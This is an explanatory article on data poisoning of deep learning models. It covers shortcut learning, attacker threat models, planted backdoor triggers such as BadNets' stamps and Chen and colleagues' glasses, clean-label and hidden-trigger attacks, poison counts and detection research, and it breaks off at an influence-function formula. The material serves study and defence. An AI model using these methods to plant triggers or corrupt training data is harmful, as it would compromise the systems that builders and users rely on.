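# Data poisoning that exploits what a deep learning model learns from its training data alone

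## How a model learns a category from examples, and who might tamper with them

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine learning system behaves as the attacker wants. It is a particular worry for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, because such a network receives no written definition of what it has to recognise. To build a spam filter or a tumour detector, people collect examples, and a training procedure searches for a rule that fits them. Anyone who can change the examples has some influence over the rule. That influence lasts because it is part of the model, whereas someone who alters an input to fool a finished model has to do so every time.

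Researchers first showed a poisoning attack in 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Others have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers and language models.

### Training a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose the inputs are photographs and the categories are "cow" and "camel". Each training example is a photograph, stored as a grid of numbers, with a label naming its category. The network is a very long formula that turns the grid into a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers in the formula, called weights. In a network trained from scratch, the weights start out random,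 so the first answers are guesses.

During training, a program automatically adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is close to zero when the right label scores far above the others, and it grows as a wrong label's score rises above the right one's. For each small batch of examples, the program computes the loss, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower it, and moves the weight a little in that direction. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. After many batches, the network usually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

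Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A *feature* is any property of the input that the network computes in this way and uses. A person could name some features, such as horns or a patch of green, but others are patterns that nobody looking at the picture would notice. The list in the last layer before the output often holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a photograph in *feature space*, where pictures that the network treats as alike lie close together. The output layer divides this space along a *decision boundary*, a surface with "cow" on one side and "camel" on the other. Training can change the answer for a picture by moving the boundary or by moving the picture's point in feature space, and an attacker who influences training may aim at either.

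Before training, the builders normally set aside a random part of the collection as a test set, and afterwards they count the model's errors on it. A good result shows that the rule the trained model applies, called its *learned definition* of the category, also works on new pictures of the same sort. That definition may differ from what people mean by "cow", and the test score does not measure the difference.

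### What 2,000 photographs leave open

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 1,000 of camels, all on sand, with every label correct. A rule based on the animal's shape would classify all 2,000 correctly, and so would a rule based only on the background's colour, or one that combines the two. All three rules would also make no errors on photographs held back from the same collection.

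Shape and background tie on loss as well as on error count. Let *a* be +1 for a cow-shaped animal and −1 for a camel-shaped one, let *b* be +1 for a green background and −1 for a sandy one, and let the score be s = w₁a + w₂b, with a positive score meaning "cow". If y is +1 for the label "cow" and −1 for "camel", the cross-entropy loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−ys)). In this collection *a*, *b* and *y* always agree, so ys always equals w₁ + w₂, and the loss depends only on that sum. Shape alone (weights 1 and 0), background alone (0 and 1) and an even mixture (½ and ½) all have a loss of 0.313, and adding more photographs of the same sort will never separate them. Their scores do differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach, where shape alone gives +1, background alone gives −1, and the even mixture gives 0, which makes both labels equally likely.

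In this toy model, gradient descent determines which of the solutions that fit the training set equally well is learned. If both weights start at zero, they grow at the same rate, which produces the even mixture. But if the background feature takes the values +3 and −3, because grass or sand fills most of the frame, the gradient on w₂ is three times the gradient on w₁. As a result, w₂ ends up three times as large, and the background contributes nine times as much to the score as the shape does. The model still classifies its whole training set correctly, but it labels the cow on the beach a camel.

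An attacker can use the same freedom. Say someone adds 50 photographs of cows on sand, each cow wearing a yellow ear tag. Every photograph is correctly labelled "cow", so checking the labels would reveal no errors. A network that relies on background alone now gets these 50 photographs wrong, so training pushes it towards a better rule. It could learn to use shape, but it could also learn "a yellow tag means cow, and otherwise go by the background". That rule makes no errors on any of the 2,050 photographs, but it classifies a camel with a yellow tag as a cow. Nothing in the data forces the network to learn the tag, but the attacker is betting that a bright, uniform tag is easier to learn than the outline of an animal.

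*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses stop signs to make the general argument. A learning algorithm processes hundreds or thousands of pictures of stop signs and extracts the patterns they share, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters. The model then labels a new picture a stop sign if it finds those patterns. In Comiter's account, even a model that does this almost perfectly has no concept of a stop sign, or of a sign at all, only a set of patterns associated with a label. Because it learns only from the data, it has "no baseline knowledge" against which a corrupted dataset might look odd. Comiter adds that nobody can read the learned rule out of a neural network, so a compromised model is hard to tell from one that merely performs badly, and neither has a faulty line of code to patch.

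The argument is sound about what the labels supply but incomplete about what happens when several rules fit them equally well. Most of the research has focused on that case.

### Which rule the network ends up with

A rule like the background rule is usually called a *shortcut*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location instead, and did no better than guessing once the experimenters broke the link between location and label.

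They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. So changing the architecture can change the definition a network learns from the same pictures and labels. The loss function and the optimiser also matter. Cross-entropy, for example, provides little further training signal once some simple predictor works. Comiter's account leaves this out. The examples supply all the information about cows, but engineering decisions made without cows in mind determine which of the rules that fit those examples the network learns.

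Shortcuts also occur outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

A model's learned definition of a category can be too narrow, so that it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. It can also be too permissive. An image classifier may label a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and networks have classified abstract patterns of curves and lines as guitars with high certainty. Such a network would accept an enormous number of images as guitars, many of which look to a person like noise, aeroplanes or food. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these networks generalise well enough, but in a direction nobody intended.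 A poisoner can exploit this permissiveness with a picture that any curator would label one way but that the network places among pictures of something else.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much models can differ while doing about equally well in ordinary testing. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading feature is informative in the training data. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought cancerous, so a model built to score well on those photographs would be expected to use the ink. Two training runs would then show the same defect, whereas two runs of an underspecified pipeline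 may show different ones.

Their clearest example is a standard epidemic model, which involves no neural network. Early infection counts determine only β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious, just as the training data in the cow example determine only w₁ + w₂. Infinitely many pairs of β and D fit the early counts equally well, but the peaks they predict differ by orders of magnitude.

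For deep learning, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test pictures they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones. The effect depends on how the pictures are altered, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

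These experiments involved no attacker, and chance alone determined which of the models that fit the data was produced. Applying the result to poisoning is therefore an inference, though a small one. If changing the random seed can change a model's behaviour on unusual inputs without affecting its test score, an attacker may be able to do the same deliberately by choosing training examples. A builder who checks only the test score will miss both kinds of change.

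Later work has mostly studied why a network learns one rule over another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it goes with the label, from its availability, roughly how easily a network extracts it. The oversized background feature in the cow example is a crude version of availability. On generated data where predictivity and availability could vary independently, deep networks tended to rely on the more available feature even where a statistically optimal classifier would have relied on the more predictive one. In practice the two properties are linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability while varying its correlation with the true label, and found that a closer correlation made it more available.

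LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved something similar for a small network. The correct label depends on whether two of the inputs differ, so neither is useful alone. A third input equals the label except in a small fraction λ of the examples. Gradient descent learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the great majority of examples correctly by a wide margin, the loss on them is too small to drive much learning of the proper rule. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not. This happens even with enough data to learn the proper rule if the shortcut were absent. When λ is held constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the proper rule but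 also keeps the shortcut.

That last detail suggests that adding good data may not overcome a planted pattern. There is also no single obvious layer to repair. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds shortcut learning throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the misleading feature and deep layers mostly losing the proper one. However, models don't always learn a planted correlation. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), the models learned four of the five correlations planted in their training sets.

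### Models that do not start from random weights

Comiter's "no baseline knowledge" is true only of a network trained from scratch. Comiter concedes in a footnote that some working systems rely partly on features that engineers designed by hand. The larger exception is now pretraining, in which developers train a network on a very large general collection and then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. A network that has already learned to tell hundreds of animals apart has features for animal shape before it sees the 2,000 photographs. If shape and another feature fit the labels equally well, it may well favour shape.

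Pretraining seems to help, but the evidence is inconclusive. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network, pretrained on Google's JFT-300M collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. It averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and its accuracy varied less between runs. On pictures with reduced contrast, however, its accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network. The networks differed in both size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

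They ran a similar test on BERT, a language model from Google, with five pretraining runs and 20 fine-tunings of each. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, all the resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed to this variation.

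A model also learns this baseline knowledge from data, during pretraining. Comiter's point therefore also applies to anyone who could add to the pretraining data, an earlier and much larger collection. A language model is pretrained on text by learning to predict missing or following words, so the words themselves serve as labels, and no one checks them. The definition it learns is often that of a task, meaning the rule it uses to choose a response when someone asks for a summary or a piece of code.

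Pretraining also helps the attacker. If the victim starts from a publicly available network, the attacker can download the same network and compute any picture's position in its feature space.

### The attacker's aims and means

Whether an attack is a serious threat depends on the assumptions behind it. Security researchers state these assumptions in a *threat model*, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The surveys of poisoning list the same three attacker goals.

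In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker wants the trained model to get one or a few specific, unaltered inputs wrong, called *targets*, and to work as before on everything else. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the *trigger*, such as the yellow tag. *Availability poisoning* makes the model worse on ordinary inputs in general, until people stop using it. Vassilev and colleagues class the first two goals as violations of integrity. Availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but a single wrong answer about one photograph does not, nor does a backdoor whose trigger appears in no test picture.

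Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and others that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. In the cow example, both yellow tags and grass appear with cows in the training set. Only someone who knows what a cow is, or who put the tags there, can tell that the tags are an attack and that the grass is there because of where cows live.

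*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the labels, the inputs or both. In *clean-label poisoning*, every poisoned example has the label a careful person would give it. NIST calls the attacker's lack of control over labels "label limit". This restriction is realistic. For example, anyone can submit a program file to the shared platforms that supply training data for malware detectors, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process will determine its label. Attacks also differ in how much data they poison, which researchers report either as a *poison count*, the number of poisoned examples, or as a *poisoning rate*, their share of the training data.

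A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing, and a *gray-box* attacker falls anywhere in between. Attackers with partial knowledge commonly train their own *surrogate model* and craft poisons against it, hoping the poisons will also work on the victim's model. A targeted attack also requires knowing the target in advance. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that an attack built around particular test inputs should not be expected to work on others, even those of the same class.

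An attacker who can alter the training data may not control the inputs the model receives after training. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because someone has to put the trigger into the input. Attackers also differ in which stage of training they can reach. Some victims outsource all of the training to another firm, which could then tamper with far more than the data.

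The table applies these headings to an invented case. A customs office sorts photographs of imported livestock, and camels carry a higher duty than cows. The office downloads a public pretrained network and fine-tunes it on 2,000 photographs from a public website, after its staff have checked every label. An importer wants the photograph of one camel to be classified as a cow, and uploads 20 subtly altered pictures of cows.

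| Part of the threat model | Usual possibilities | The importer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One target, a backdoor, or general damage | One target: a single camel photograph that should come out as "cow" |
| What the attacker can change | Inputs, labels or both, in some number | Inputs only (clean-label); 20 poisons among 2,020 photographs, a poisoning rate of about 1% |
| Knowledge of model and data | White-box, gray-box or black-box | Gray-box: knows the public pretrained network and the target, but not the other 2,000 photographs or the final weights |
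| Control over test inputs | None, or the ability to add a trigger | None: the office's own camera takes the photograph, and the importer has only an earlier copy |
| Training stage reached | Pretraining, training from scratch, fine-tuning, or the whole process | Fine-tuning |

To measure how dangerous the importer is, an experimenter would repeat the attack with many target photographs and calculate the share that the fine-tuned model classifies as "cow". This share is the *attack success rate*, and it holds only for the row entries under which the experimenter measured it. The labels affect this rate most. If the office trusted uploaders' captions, the importer would need no subtle alterations and hardly any knowledge of the network. A few copies of the camel photograph with the caption "cow" might well be enough.

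## The first attacks: false labels and planted triggers

Until 2017, most research treated poisoning as a way to make a model less accurate. The attacker added bad data and the model made more mistakes, which its owner could in principle notice. Deep networks also seemed to tolerate bad data fairly well. Then two groups described attacks in which mislabelled pictures taught a network a second rule, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same.

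### Poisoning as damage

The spam filters of the early 2000s worked by counting words. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "meeting" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The filter will treat the word as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If spammers add "meeting" to another 100 of the spam messages, and users mark these as spam, the count becomes 102 to 100 and the word is no longer useful as evidence. If they do this with enough everyday words, the filter starts blocking legitimate mail, even though every label it learned from is correct.

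In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. This was two years before the attack on worm signatures that NIST counts as the first poisoning attack. But in 2005 Lowd and Meek reported that retraining a filter stopped all the word-adding attacks they had tried, even when the retraining data was poisoned.

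A carefully built example can do far more harm than one that is only mislabelled. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that draws the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest gap between them. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary runs, so a single example can move it a long way. In one test, they labelled a picture of a handwritten 7 as a 1, then repeatedly made small changes to its pixels in the direction that most increased the retrained classifier's loss on a separate set of pictures. The bottom of the 7 gradually straightened until the digit resembled a 1. In the runs they illustrate, on three pairs of digits, adding one such picture to 100 training pictures raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling the picture without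 changing its pixels had a much smaller effect. Results varied a good deal between random samples, and the attacker knew the whole training set.

This method did not carry over to neural networks. To improve a poison, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change if one pixel of the poison changed, so one optimisation problem contains another. Earlier attacks had a formula for this, but it applied only to simpler models, and the computing time grew with the cube of the number of weights. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that needs less computation. The attacker trains a network for a limited number of steps and then runs the steps in reverse, recomputing the earlier weights instead of storing them. During the reverse pass, the attacker adds up how much each pixel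 of the poison contributed to the final loss.

They first tried this on small models that sorted email, each trained on 100 messages. When the attacker controlled 15% of the data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. On a collection of ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

In their one test on a deep network, however, they added ten poisons to 1,000 pictures of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. Its error barely changed, while a linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case, and named the lack of a fuller test as their main limitation.

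In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) also added 100 randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one, and a network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Of 100 random labels, about ten fall on each of the ten digits, so with the correct label included, the true digit has about eleven labels and every other digit has about ten. Given enough data, a network can learn from even that small difference. But the errors cancel out only because they are random, and an attacker can choose wrong labels that all agree.

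Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) later suggested in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* why attacks on overall accuracy tended to work only on simple models. A network with enough capacity can memorise the bad examples without changing its other answers, which is also what a backdoor requires.

### A stamp that is enough for a class

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another firm to train a network and accepts it if it does well on pictures the firm has never seen. A dishonest firm could set the weights by hand, but Gu and colleagues mainly poisoned the training data. They copied randomly chosen pictures of digits, changed the copies' labels, and lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all ordinary digits.

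They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label with the single-pixel trigger. On clean pictures, the error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On stamped test pictures, the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. In another version, a stamp made the network read every digit as the next one up, and this worked on more than 99% of stamped pictures.

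These attacks used a lot of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded when stamped pictures made up only 10% of the training data, but for handwritten digits that is thousands of pictures. In some runs they also had to change the training settings, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

Their second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. A yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. A picture of a flower did so 93.7% of the time, and a picture of a bomb 94.2%. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the original network, 89.3% for the one trained with the square, 90.2% with the flower and 87.1% with the bomb. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more sharply, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so an owner who checked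 each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor also survived some retraining. A user who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs might retrain only the last three layers. After those layers were retrained on clean Swedish pictures, the network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted in the same way from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Some neurons in the backdoored network's earlier layers fired only when the trigger was present, and retraining had not changed those layers.

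Section 1's customs example ended with the guess that a few copies of one photograph with a false caption might be enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested something very close to this in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). Their attacker can only add examples to the training set, and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They made five copies of one person's photograph, added slight random noise to each, and labelled them with someone else's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on clean faces was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison.

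This kind of attack works for only one face. Chen and colleagues used patterns as triggers so that anyone could get in. They blended a pattern k into an ordinary photograph x to make the poisoned picture αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training pictures, which someone might inspect, and a strong one after training. When the pattern was a pair of glasses, they blended only the pixels that the glasses cover.

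| Trigger | Strength in training and afterwards | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | Same in both | 5 | 100% |
| Cartoon of Hello Kitty | 2%, then 20% | 115 | 83.0% |
| Random coloured dots | 20%, then 50% | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 20%, then 100% | 57 | Above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 20%, then 100% | 57 | 7.25% |
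| Any of the glasses tested | 20%, then 100% | 577 | Above 90% |

The choice of trigger affects how well the attack works. Chen and colleagues suggest that the purple sunglasses worked better because they change a larger area around the eyes and so are easier to learn.

Fifty-seven poisons among 600,000 images is a poisoning rate of less than 0.01%, but the poisons carried more weight in training than that rate suggests. The dataset had about 470 images per person on average, so 57 poisons would make up roughly a tenth of the images under a typical target's name. The training procedure also drew the same number of images for each person in every pass, so the hundreds of thousands of images of other people did not dilute the poisons.

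Real glasses were less reliable than digital ones. Five friends of the researchers posed in real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the attack worked only when the poisons included both digitally edited pictures and photographs of people wearing the glasses. With 40 poisons, the sunglasses worked every time for two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons.

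Chen and colleagues also attacked a pretrained face network in which the victim retrained only the last layer, a useful test of whether good features learned beforehand protect a model. Five copies of a single photograph still worked every time. The Hello Kitty pattern became much harder to plant, needing 1,154 poisons to reach a 92.7% success rate. The random dots reached 99.86% with only 11 poisons, far fewer than before, presumably because the existing features happened to respond to them.

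### Why the network learns the stamp

Suppose an attacker adds 50 pictures of 3s to a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled pictures of digits. Each added picture has a white stamp in one corner and the label 7. A network that goes by shape alone gets these 50 wrong, while one that answers 7 whenever the stamp is present, and otherwise goes by shape, gets all 10,050 right, because every stamped picture is labelled 7.

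A network that goes by shape gets only 50 of the 10,050 training pictures wrong, or half a per cent, but those 50 can account for most of its loss. Suppose it scores the true digit 5 points above its only serious rival. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−5)), about 0.0067, on a correctly labelled picture, and log(1 + e^5), about 5.0067, on a stamped 3 labelled 7. The 10,000 clean pictures add up to a loss of about 67 and the 50 poisoned ones to about 250, nearly four-fifths of the total.

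Training can remove almost all of that 250 by giving the stamp a weight of 10 in favour of "7". The 5-point lead for "3" becomes a 5-point lead for "7", and the loss on the poisons falls to about 0.3. The loss on the clean pictures doesn't change, because the corner is dark in all of them and the stamp's weight adds nothing to their scores.

A large network could memorise the 50 pictures one by one, but the stamp is easier to learn because all 50 push its weight in the same direction. Details peculiar to one picture get a push only from that picture. Random labels push in many directions and largely cancel out, which is why the networks of Rolnick and colleagues could still learn from data with so many of them.

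When Turner and colleagues repeated the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it worked with about 75 stamped and mislabelled pictures among 50,000. That is 0.15%, compared with 10% in the original experiment.

### Why correct labels remove the pressure, and how to restore it

Mislabelled pictures are easy to spot if anyone looks. An attacker can avoid mislabelling by stamping only genuine 7s, but a network can already classify those pictures by shape. In the example above, each has a loss of only 0.0067, with or without the stamp.

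The push a picture gives the stamp's weight equals 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the picture's label. That is 0.993 for a stamped 3 labeled 7, but only 0.0067, about 150 times less, for a stamped 7 labeled 7. The stamp gains some weight early in training, before the network has learned the shapes. But to turn a 3 into a 7 later, it has to overcome the full 5-point lead that shape gives to "3". LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 proof about shortcuts depends on the same effect.

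Turner and colleagues confirmed that the simple version fails. They stamped correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures from one class at a time. Even when they stamped 1,250 of a class's 5,000 pictures, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes.

They solved this by making the poisons hard to classify without the stamp. In one method, the attacker slightly alters each picture in the direction that most increases a separately trained network's loss, then adds the stamp and keeps the true label. Turner and colleagues limited the total change to a length of 300, or about 5 levels out of 255 for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Every altered picture they inspected still matched its label. In the digit example, if such a change turned a 5-point lead for "7" into a 2-point deficit, the push on the stamp's weight would go back up to 0.88.

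With 75 of these pictures, the success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes, and accuracy on clean pictures did not noticeably change. The tagged cows on sand in Section 1 worked the same way.

Turner and colleagues also checked whether the network was relying on the stamp. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned pictures was low, often lower than on clean ones. When they removed the stamps, the loss was high, so the network had not learned to recognise the altered animals or vehicles by their own features.

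Poisoned pictures can also be too hard to recognize for the attack to work well. Adding a little random noise to them helped the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. The researchers think this is because a very noisy picture has no visible features left, so even a weak link between stamp and label is enough to classify it. After training, the attacker will put the stamp on clear pictures of other classes, whose visible features will outweigh a weak link. Alterations that introduce features of a wrong class work better, because the network has to learn to rely on the stamp even when other features point to a different label.

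Many developers randomly flip and crop their pictures during training, which made a stamp in one corner almost useless. Putting the stamp in all four corners made the attack work again, and the flipping and cropping then made it more successful than before. Turner and colleagues suspect that flipping and cropping make the training task harder, so the network relies more on the stamp. They also tried a much fainter stamp, which needed at least 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint stamp worked on more than 20% of test pictures, a fully visible one worked on almost all of them.

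### Triggers that are hidden or ordinary

Someone who inspects the data might notice that many pictures share a pattern, even if the labels are correct and the stamp is faint. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced a way to leave the trigger out of the training data. The attacker alters correctly labelled pictures so that a known network maps them close in feature space to pictures of another class that have the trigger. The victim's model then learns to give that region the altered pictures' label, and the attacker doesn't reveal the trigger until after training.

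Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that this attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch. This is probably because such a network learns its own feature space, where the altered pictures may not lie near the triggered ones. Their own attack was the first with a hidden trigger to succeed on such networks. It alters the poisoned pictures so that training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on openly mislabelled, triggered pictures would. The attacker also selects which pictures to poison, and retrains the surrogate model while crafting the poisons to keep them effective. The attack worked on ImageNet and against models whose details the attacker did not know.

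Another way to avoid suspicion is to use a trigger that would look normal in the picture. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers collected 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven everyday objects as triggers, and used them to poison three common types of face-recognition network. The attacks were effective, though this depended on which objects the network responded to. Digitally pasting an object into the training images was enough for someone wearing the real object to set off the backdoor, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed mixed poisons.

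### Room for a second rule

These experiments don't explain why a network can hold a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives a precise answer for a simplified setting, based on a quantity called *memorisation capacity*. This capacity depends on the true rule and on the rules the learner can choose from. It is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the learner could label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1.

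The stamp in the digit example fits this definition. Since the corner pixel is always dark in ordinary pictures, its weight can take any value without changing the classifier's answer on any ordinary picture. More generally, if a linear classifier has d inputs but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. A digit picture has 784 pixels, so if ordinary digits varied in only 600 directions, there would be room for at least 184 separate triggers. When d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern will usually work as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary data look like.

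Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is at least one, and that none can succeed if it is zero. The capacity can be zero, for instance, when ordinary data fill the space in every direction, because a linear boundary through the origin then cannot move without changing the label of some ordinary input. They also show that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the amount of clean data, so a large enough fixed number works however small a share of the training set it is.

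The theory assumes two classes, mislabelled poisons, and a learner that always finds a rule with no training errors. If every poison has a false label, any rule without training errors must give the stamped pictures the attacker's label. With correct labels, a rule can ignore the stamp and still make no errors, so the proof no longer applies and the outcome depends on which rule training produces. The bound on the number of poisons is also far too high to explain the experiments. It grows with a standard measure of how complex the learner's rules can be, which for a deep network would mean millions of poisons, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 57.

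Making a network too small to learn a stamp from 50 pictures might also prevent it from learning an unusual breed of dog from 50 pictures. Many real categories have rare members like this, which a model must learn from very few examples.

### Telling a trigger from a feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start from this overlap between rare features and triggers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label "cat". A network trained on the modified dataset became more likely to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

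Some triggers occur in training data without an attacker planting them. In the unaltered ImageNet data, tennis balls are such a strong sign of the class "tennis ball" that adding one to a picture of something else can change how a network classifies the picture. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to pictures of other classes made networks more likely to classify them as deer.

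They conclude from such cases, as noted in Section 1, that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without further assumptions. Classical statistical methods can find planted data points because they assume a known pattern for the genuine ones, such as a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. They support the claim with examples and this general argument, but do not formally prove that the distinction is impossible. The claim also covers only evidence in the data themselves, and a curator may have other evidence, such as knowing that all the cats in hats came from one new account.

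Every defence therefore needs some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. In one experiment, they put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, gave those pictures the same false label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned pictures a half contained, the more confidently the network gave the false label to pictures with the square, while its output on clean pictures did not change.

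The measure can fail when there are too many poisoned examples. In one experiment with 5% poison, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data made the trigger detectable again. The method would also pick out the wrong examples if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because an attacker could then use the natural feature as a better trigger.

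## Correctly labelled examples that cause one chosen input to be misclassified

The importer in Section 1's customs example can't change the office's labels or put a trigger in front of its camera. Label-consistent backdoors remove the need to change labels, but they still require a trigger. The importer needs a correctly labelled picture that changes the model's answer for a different, unaltered picture. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found several ways to make such pictures, first for networks whose features stay fixed and then for networks trained from scratch.

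### Altering one training photograph

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, were mainly interested in explaining predictions. They wanted to trace a model's answer back to the training examples responsible for it. An influence function estimates how the answer would change if one training example were slightly different, without retraining the model. If someone changes the pixels of a training picture by a small amount δ, the estimated change in the loss on a test picture is proportional to

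−∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · [∇ₓ∇_θ L(train)] · δ

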